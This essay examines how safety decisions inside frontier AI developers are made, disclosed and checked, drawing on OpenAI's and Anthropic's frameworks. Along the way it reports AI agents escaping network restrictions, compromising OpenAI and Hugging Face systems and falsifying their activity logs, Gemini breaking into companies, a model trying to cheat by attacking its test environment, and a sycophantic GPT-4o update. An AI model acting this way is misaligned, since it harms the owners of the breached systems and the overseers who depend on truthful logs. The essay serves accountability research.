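# How discretionary decisions inside AI developers can be disclosed and checked

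## What AI developers decide for themselves, and why it is hard to see

A few companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Before a model comes out, people inside the company judge whether it is safe enough to release, which protections it needs, and whether the company's own rules apply to it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety rules and follow them, but the developers still choose the thresholds in those rules.

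Discretion is the authority to choose between courses of action, including doing nothing, where the rules do not settle the choice. A company has discretion where it has no rule, and also where its rule requires "adequate" protection but leaves the company to judge what is adequate. Doctors and judges have discretion too, but discretion at AI developers raises a problem because the same company makes the choice, profits from some of the possible answers, and writes most of what outsiders can read about it.

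Much of that material consists of safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published document that states which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a document. The first framework dates from September 2023. Nine of the twelve companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse requests, filtering misuse, monitoring, or restricting access.

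A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, calls these cards an important mechanism for transparency and public accountability. The claim about accountability is doubtful, because a card by itself doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about it.

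### Six kinds of decision

The most familiar discretionary decision is whether to release a model. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of its large jump in capabilities. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this decision. In the LessWrong thread *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, a commenter quotes Anthropic's statement to that effect and disagrees with another reader about what it means. One thought the framework had failed to hold back a dangerous model, while the other thought the danger was a specific one that the framework was not meant to cover. On either reading, the framework left the decision to people at Anthropic.

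Choosing safeguards is a separate decision, because a company can release the same model with strong or weak protections. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. This meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released it, with what the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The framework requires stronger safeguards at that level, but OpenAI itself chose them and judged them sufficient.

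An exception, or waiver, lets a named case depart from a rule that stays in force. Developers can also exempt a whole class of work, as one public example shows. In late November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that alignment work (getting models to behave as people intend), security work and safety work are all exempt, and that Anthropic itself decides what separates them from research that makes models more capable. A team that wants to use a new model during the 14 days therefore has an obvious reason to describe its project as safety work.

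Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain that earlier definitions covered only models that the developer keeps to itself, and so missed a public model that also writes the company's training code or runs its safety tests. They cite Anthropic's statement that its staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of the model's development. Anthropic then declined to offer the model to the public.

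Staff at an AI developer also decide what counts as an incident and how serious it is. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long, multi-step tasks on their own) got round network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and tests. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. If the first person to look at an event judges it minor, the people who could have recognised its significance may never hear of it.

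The sixth kind is changing the rules themselves. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of the policy, the new version puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. A critical reading on LessWrong, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, finds that no hard commitments remain, only soft ones and aspirational goals. That may be too harsh, since the rewrite also introduced regular public risk reports. But a company that can rewrite its framework can also change what counts as breaking it, so this power affects the limits on the other five kinds of decision.

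### Why so little of this is visible

A release is public, but most of an AI developer's other decisions leave no trace outside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Their examples of the earlier ones are fairly mundane: which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run, and which incidents to class as minor.

Developers choose what to disclose even when they publish long reports. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed evaluation reports and found that most omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access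 to the model they had. Without knowing the level of access, readers cannot tell whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or from evaluators who saw very little of it.

Incidents can go undisclosed for months. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May.

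Even a developer's restraint is hard for outsiders to confirm. When Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November to January, Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the day training began. Tech Trenches still believes the delay is real, because Anthropic also mentioned one in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk made the filing believable, even though it gave outsiders little new information.

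### Why better rules do not make the problem go away

Stricter rules can't easily replace judgment, partly because the risks are new. Microsoft says in its framework, which METR quotes, that it uses qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while the understanding of frontier risk is still "nascent and evolving". Companies have an interest in believing this, but it is probably true, since nobody can write a precise rule for a danger that nobody has yet encountered.

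Test results are also ambiguous. OpenAI first thought that Astra might reach the Critical level, and concluded that it did after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. OpenAI could not determine from the written threshold how much evidence was enough, or what to do with the model in the meantime.

A fixed rule shifts the judgment to defining and measuring what triggers it. By 2025, for example, it was roughly the custom among developers to publish a system card for every frontier model. In April of that year OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, and *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (TechCrunch, 2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". By that account the release did not break the custom, but OpenAI itself had decided whether the model counted as "frontier".

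Anthropic's framework requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Anthropic agreed that Mythos Preview was such a model, but the post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed its deadline. Part of the argument depends on when the model counted as publicly deployed. A numerical trigger would also require judgment, because someone still has to choose the test, the number of attempts, and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities.

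Rules are still worth having. What "deployed" means is a much narrower question than whether a model is safe, and outsiders have some hope of making progress when they argue about it.

### Confining, structuring and checking

Lawyers faced this problem in government long before it arose in AI. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis wrote about police, prosecutors, immigration officers and regulators. He wanted to abolish unnecessary discretion and to confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting its boundaries, mainly through rules. Structuring it means controlling how officials use their power within those boundaries, mainly through openness, such as published criteria, stated reasons and a chance for the affected person to reply. Checking it means having someone else supervise or review the decision.

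In an AI company, a rule against releasing any model above a certain threshold without named safeguards would confine discretion. A duty to write down and publish the reasons for each release would structure it, and an outsider's review of those reasons would check it. Davis wanted the optimum degree of confining, structuring and checking for each power in each set of circumstances, rather than as much as possible.

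The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970), reviewing the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, complained that Davis never explains how to find that optimum and offers no before-and-after evidence that his remedies reduce injustice. Reiss guessed that openness was the most important remedy and also the easiest to subvert, since the real business can move from an open courtroom to the judge's chambers. He also thought that rules can create arbitrary discretion, because more detail gives officials more to choose from. GPT-4.1 fits the worry about openness rather well, since it fell outside an existing practice of publishing, and the Mythos dispute fits the worry about rules.

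Davis's approach is also an imperfect fit for AI developers because he wrote about justice for individual parties and deliberately left out policies that affect whole groups. A person whose visa application fails knows that it failed and can ask why. Nobody is in quite the same position when a company releases a model, because the people it might harm do not yet know who they are. In Davis's cases, structuring relies partly on the affected person to demand reasons, so with AI developers someone else has to demand them.

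### Seeing, explaining and changing the outcome

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough, even if the forum imposes none. Consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and Bovens also counts a veto as one. A forum without power of its own can work through one that has it, as an ombudsman does when parliament takes up his findings.

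This account distinguishes transparency, answerability and oversight, which people often confuse. Transparency means that others can see what the company did. Bovens does not count it as accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Answerability means that someone at the company must explain the decision to somebody entitled to ask. Oversight here means that someone other than the decider can change the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a similar distinction, arguing that a record of who decided what by itself provides only answerability, and that the name on the record is decoration if the record can change nothing.

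Anthropic published the Mythos Preview risk report with passages blacked out. The public could see part of the reasoning but had no right to an answer about it, which is transparency without answerability or oversight. Anthropic also promised to show the blacked-out text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. If it had bound itself to answer their objections, that would have been answerability without transparency, and the reviewers would still have had no power over the model. An official who could block the model by a private order, without hearing the company's reasons or giving any, would have oversight without transparency or answerability.

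Bovens treats accountability mainly as an account that an actor gives after the fact. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that some decisions cannot be reversed, and that control over those exists only if someone can prevent or constrain them beforehand. Even an excellent explanation of such a decision comes too late to help the people it harmed, though it can make later decision-makers more careful.

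### Should developers keep this power?

The case for leaving these decisions to developers rests on expertise, speed and secrecy. The people who trained and tested a model usually know most about it, and Reiss observed that every profession is defined by discretionary judgment that ordinarily only peers review. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts slow political institutions with AI, which went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A threshold fixed in statute could be out of date before it took effect.

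Developers can also use their discretion to be more cautious than the rules require. The developer of Mythos Preview could have released it to everyone without violating its own framework.

Charnock and colleagues describe developers' worries about disclosure. Figures on computing power reveal research strategy to competitors, and news that a company is shifting its computers to internal research might push rivals to do the same. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive material to regulators or trusted outsiders. Some of that material, such as which family a model belongs to, could be made public after a short delay. They admit that this cannot remove a company's fear that a regulator will object to what it reads. That fear is a poor reason for secrecy, though, because regulators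 exist to raise such objections.

But developers have a conflict of interest. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026, and argue that commitments on this scale are a bet on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei himself warns of a race to the bottom that commercial incentives make worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He also writes there that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a remark that the blogger Zvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and considers conclusive. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei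 proposes letting regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

Two objections to that remedy deserve some weight. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Zvi, who supports independent audits of risk reports, asks who would decide what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough. Whoever decides would also have discretion, and Davis's remedies would apply to them too.

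Expertise and speed are decent reasons to let the developer decide first, but much weaker reasons to prevent outsiders from examining the decision later. The need for secrecy is at most a reason to limit who examines it.

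## Finding where judgment enters a developer's rules

One way to find the discretion in a safety framework is to ask six questions about every decision it covers: what triggers the decision, what counts as evidence, who decides, who can override that person, who can amend the rule, and who learns of the result. The company keeps its discretion wherever the framework leaves one of these questions open.

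Whether a rule leaves room for judgment often depends on a few words. "May" and "can" permit an action without requiring it. "Appropriate", "sufficient" and "significant" call for a judgment, so the reader has to look for who makes it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for a step as drastic as pausing development.

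The word "will" needs just as much attention. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises that it "will work with third-parties" to evaluate its models independently, but only "if we deem" that a release warrants deeper testing, and only when outside testing is "available and feasible". If OpenAI released a model without outside testing, it would break this promise only if it had already decided that such testing was warranted. Readers can check a promise like this by trying to describe an event that would clearly break it. If nobody outside the company could recognise such an event, the promise doesn't commit the company to much.

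### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, question by question

The framework dates from April 2025 and covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" ability significantly increases an existing danger, and one with "Critical" ability creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well. The harms in question are thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

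OpenAI exercises judgment before any model reaches a threshold, when it chooses which dangers to track. It tracks dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and moved it to other company policies, so a model could become extremely persuasive without crossing any of the framework's thresholds.

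The evidence starts with automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would be warning signs. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for a "deep dive" such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The finding also reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This is reasonable because OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. But OpenAI could also use that judgment to discount an alarming score.

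OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. He can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". He appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any final decision the group has to make. Overriding the group is therefore an ordinary use of his authority and requires nobody's permission. The board may reverse a decision "where necessary", and under a later agreement with California, the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

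The chief executive also makes the final decision inside the company on amendments. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which is then handled like any other. So the person the framework is supposed to constrain can approve a change to it, subject to the board. OpenAI used this power in April 2025 to remove two lower levels, "Low" and "Medium", saying they had played no part in its actual work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that the lower levels had helped people compare how dangerous different models were. Both points can be true, since outsiders can learn from a level even if it triggers no action within the company.

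OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for "major deployments", with redactions where necessary. It also promises to document the advisory group's decision and reasoning internally. Employees, but not the public, can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. OpenAI could therefore publish its reasons for releasing a model without disclosing that its own advisers had objected.

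Another clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The case for the clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere.

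These conditions are fairly demanding, but they let the least careful developer set the minimum standard. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Standards could also weaken less visibly. The advisory group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and nothing in that part of the framework requires OpenAI to announce how much this affected the group's judgment.

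### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made when it restructured, calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one.

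The criticism is fair about stopping work. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. The newer document defines its top level for hacking in almost the same way but includes no explicit duty to halt development at that level. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI judges what is acceptable.

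The two documents also treat internal deployment differently. The Preparedness Framework can apply to an AI agent that only OpenAI's staff use, if it is a substantial advance on earlier agents. The newer document covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. A reader would want to know which cases.

Not For Private Gain also objects that in the newer document OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. That is weak, but OpenAI's older promise to use outside evaluators applies only when it deems them necessary, so the change is smaller than it looks. The complaint that the newer document gives the Safety Advisory Group less responsibility also needs some qualification, because in that document OpenAI refers readers to the older framework for details of how it decides on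 deployment.

In other respects the newer document is stricter. It counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage, a much lower threshold than thousands of casualties. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of dangers, although OpenAI describes its approach to both as largely exploratory. It also requires OpenAI to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, while the Preparedness Framework has no such deadline. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the newer document, and the Safety and Security Committee sees the material ones "for oversight", which leaves open whether the committee can reject them.

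Anyone checking whether OpenAI followed its own rules has to specify which document they mean. The one OpenAI wrote for itself contains the stronger duty to stop, but the penalties under SB 53 apply to the newer one.

### How other developers' frameworks compare

The table applies the six questions to OpenAI's older framework and three others. One row combines the questions about deciding and overriding, and another combines those about amending and learning the result. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, come from METR's comparison of frameworks, updated in December 2025, and from the scoring by Stelling and colleagues. The Anthropic column describes the February 2026 version of its framework.

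| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | xAI, Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers action?** | "High" or "Critical" ability in three fields | An overall assessment of risk; a "significantly more capable" model requires a published discussion | Critical Capability Levels, at which a model "may pose heightened risk" without mitigation | Thresholds that xAI "may utilize" |
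| **What counts as evidence?** | Test scores and "holistic judgment" | Anthropic's own risk reports | Evaluations, including whether a model gives weapon-makers "uplift in reference scenarios" | Mainly scores on quantitative benchmarks |
| **Who decides, and who can override?** | Chief executive decides; board may reverse | Anthropic; its share prospectus leaves the final say over releases unclear | No dedicated risk executive | No dedicated risk executive |
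| **Who amends, and who learns of the result?** | Chief executive, after advice; the public gets results for "major deployments" | Anthropic; the public gets risk reports with redactions | Google, under the framework's own update clause | xAI, under the framework's own update clause |

xAI's framework is the weak case. Its "may" covers the thresholds, the measurements and the procedures all at once, so xAI could use none of them and still have acted consistently with that sentence. METR also lists xAI among the companies whose frameworks have no conditions for halting development.

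Google's "may", by contrast, expresses uncertainty about what the model might do and doesn't give Google permission to do or omit anything. The discretion comes from other words. For weapons, Google has to judge whether a model would help "low to medium resourced actors" cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Two careful people could disagree about that after seeing the same test results.

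The entry on who has the final say at Anthropic relies on *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), in which Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, discusses the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model. Knowing who appoints a company's directors does not tell a reader who approves its next model.

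Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored all twelve developers' frameworks then in existence on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see the basis for it.

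Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve made on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. That gap was the largest in any of the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices that already exist elsewhere, which they can't do for the analysis of AI risks. This seems right, since writing down who has a veto doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

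Scores on several individual criteria were worse than the overall median. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero. Only Anthropic described a similar post in detail, scoring 75%, while three others mentioned a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company has tolerated too much.

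Stelling and colleagues acknowledge several of the study's limits. They scored documents, so a careful company with a thin document would score lower than a company that ignores a detailed one. They checked whether a commitment was present without assessing its quality, and the scoring required subjective judgment. The benchmark is also open to dispute because it comes from an earlier framework by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos is also an author of the scoring study. Readers who doubt that nuclear power is the right model for AI will give the percentages less weight. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and OpenAI's second framework, so its 34% score for Anthropic applies to a text no longer in force.

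### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

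There is a case for such a condition. If a relatively careful company stops while others continue, the others will soon have the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. A company without a lead would also gain little time for safety work before rivals passed it. The company might therefore break an unconditional pledge when it mattered, and a pledge that nobody expects it to keep has little value.

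Critics, such as the LessWrong reader who found only soft commitments left, reply that the change removes what made the policy a constraint. Stelling and colleagues raise a broader worry about OpenAI and others that also applies here. If every company's caution depends on its rivals' conduct, each can cite another as its reason for continuing, and no company has to be the first to stop.

The six questions also reveal a problem with evidence. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had to judge whether its own safeguards were adequate. That already required discretion, but an auditor could look for the relevant facts inside the company. Under the new condition, someone must also judge how far ahead Anthropic is and whether that lead is "significant". Anthropic can only estimate its lead because rivals keep their unreleased models secret, and an outsider would need information about several companies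 to check the estimate.

When OpenAI slowed its own work in August 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios described the contrast as a bit of a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Later that year, Anthropic did postpone training its next model. So the company can still stop without a pledge, but outsiders can no longer tell in advance what would make it do so.

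### OpenAI reaches a level it had not prepared for

OpenAI kept its duty to halt, and then met a case that its Preparedness Framework did not really cover. The framework had defined Critical capability but had not specified safeguards for it, and OpenAI "expect[ed]" to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 text, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

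In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. However, the framework requires a halt at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was at that level. "Cannot rule out" put Astra in an intermediate position, where the framework calls for extra safeguards but gives no definite instruction to stop.

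By 18 August the measures had grown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The measures were a real burden, and the new monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

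A company can narrow its discretion without removing it, as OpenAI does in one of its new monitoring rules. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams still have to judge whether the alarm is false, but the default is to pause if they are unsure at the deadline. The broader decisions about Astra had no comparable default.

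OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" on 1 September and set out its evidence in some detail. Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have met those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. This is good evidence, and OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing a commercially inconvenient finding.

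The judgment that Astra's safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests designed to get past its training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of one set of these tests, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI is supposed to set a level of effectiveness for each safeguard, and its announcement did not give one. Readers therefore could not tell how low a refusal rate OpenAI would have accepted.

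Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on how strictly the rule is read. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until the framework had safeguards for Critical models. Instead, it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation and without a revised framework. On a looser reading, OpenAI only needed to have "specified" its safeguards somewhere, and by then it had new requirements in place and had described many of them in its posts. The framework doesn't settle where the specification must appear, how detailed it must be, or who must approve it.

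OpenAI's account supports the looser reading. In its 7 August post, OpenAI described the framework as a guide for identifying progress in capability and then planning what to do as those capabilities emerge. On that view, OpenAI is meant to choose safeguards under the framework when the model arrives. On 18 August, OpenAI added that upcoming models needed a broader approach than the existing framework.

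Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI paused some of its work and credits the company with recognising the problem. It objects that OpenAI "improvised at the moment of need" when the framework was supposed to supply standards in advance, so people were choosing the safeguards with a finished or nearly finished model waiting. That criticism seems largely right. OpenAI probably could not have written every detail in 2025, when it knew less about what such a model would be like. But it could have settled some things that did not depend on the model, such as who must approve the new standards and whether training may continue in the meantime.

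OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress. OpenAI wrote on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it was still "working on a framework" for its new practices. It wanted structured safety documentation before any further frontier training of this kind, ideally a "safety case", which is an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. On 19 November, Stokel-Walker still described the old division of roles between the advisory group and the chief executive.

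OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but only "potentially" to update it. Not For Private Gain points out that by September the text was 17 months old. It did not reflect the company's new legal structure. However, a review that changed nothing would still keep the promise, and outsiders could not tell whether one had taken place.

OpenAI has changed its practice before revising its rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public. These reviews add checks at points where the 2025 framework had few. But OpenAI also writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment within its scope. The looser wording may simply reflect the larger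 number of decisions, many of them minor, but if OpenAI carries it into the revised framework, the company will be able to choose which decisions its advisers see.

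## Recording a decision and choosing what to publish

OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally. How much that helps a director or an auditor later depends on what the document contains and when it is written. A decision record is a dated entry that a company makes before a decision takes effect, giving the evidence, the objections, the decision-maker and the reasons.

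### What belongs in the record

A good record starts with the question, since its wording often determines which evidence counts. For the same update, the answer to "Do users prefer this update?" could be yes while the answer to "Is this update safe for people who ask the model for personal advice?" is no. The record then describes the evidence in enough detail that a stranger could find the test results, and finally lists the uncertainties, including anything that nobody tested.

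Each objection needs a written reply, and both should be in the words of the people who wrote them. The record also includes the name of the person who decides, what would make the company reverse the decision, who could reverse it, how long that would take, and a date when someone will review it even if nothing seems wrong.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar. Their record lists the sources of the evidence, who objected in advance and on what grounds, who made the decision, whether the company could still halt or reverse it, and the eventual result. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. They therefore have an interest in companies adopting the idea, so their claims about its benefits should be treated with some care, though a company could keep such records in an ordinary document without buying anything.

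The review date resembles a proposed rule for AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless someone renewed it. The rule is meant to prevent an agent from running on after the person who set it up has moved on. A decision to release a model can also become outdated, if people start using the model for something its developer never considered.

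Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to name a person because often no one is held responsible for a committee's decision. They accept that people who fear blame will choose whatever is easiest to defend, and give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They therefore propose judging the decision by how the person made it: whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against critics. Someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly could then defend it. This should help, although a nervous manager could still fill the record with enough caveats to excuse any outcome.

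The records make up a decision register, and the public would see a summary of each entry. A company could also publish totals: how many decisions it recorded, how many were challenged, and how many it changed or stopped as a result. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number changed after a challenge is the most informative about control. But staff could inflate it by raising trivial objections and then accepting them, so someone outside the company would need to read a sample of the entries.

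A company can start a register without a new law or an agreement with its rivals. It would still have to choose which decisions are important enough to record, and that choice is also discretionary. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that signing their names does not slow down surgeons, pilots and judges, but they offer no measurements, and careful records surely take some time. A company could reasonably write one page about a change it can undo in an hour and much more about one it cannot undo.

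They would hold a public review after any sufficiently serious bad outcome, or after a credible sign that the process had failed, so that naming someone on a record has practical consequences.

### Why the record has to come first

If staff write the record after the decision, it may show that somebody objected without showing whether the decision-maker heard the objection in time for it to change the decision.

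Writing first also fixes the standard of success before testing. Medical researchers register a trial's success criteria before they see the results, because otherwise they could be tempted to choose criteria that the results meet. A developer that decides after testing how much misbehaviour it will tolerate has the same temptation.

Memories of a decision can also be unreliable. Once a release has gone wrong, the doubts seem more important than they did at the time, and the people involved have reasons to remember them differently. A dated entry protects the person who made the decision as well as anyone who objected, because it records what the decision-maker could reasonably have known.

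A record's date has to be trustworthy, so staff should correct the record by adding to it and leave the original text in place. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that an AI agent should never write the account of its own actions. In the OpenAI incident that engineers came to understand in July 2026, agents had falsified their activity logs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) contains enough detail to rebuild much of the record that someone could have written before the launch.

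OpenAI says the question was whether to hold back the update because of its expert testers' doubts when the other results, mainly from automated evaluations and an A/B test, were good. The automated evaluations covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one, and they seemed to like it.

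The doubts came from staff who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

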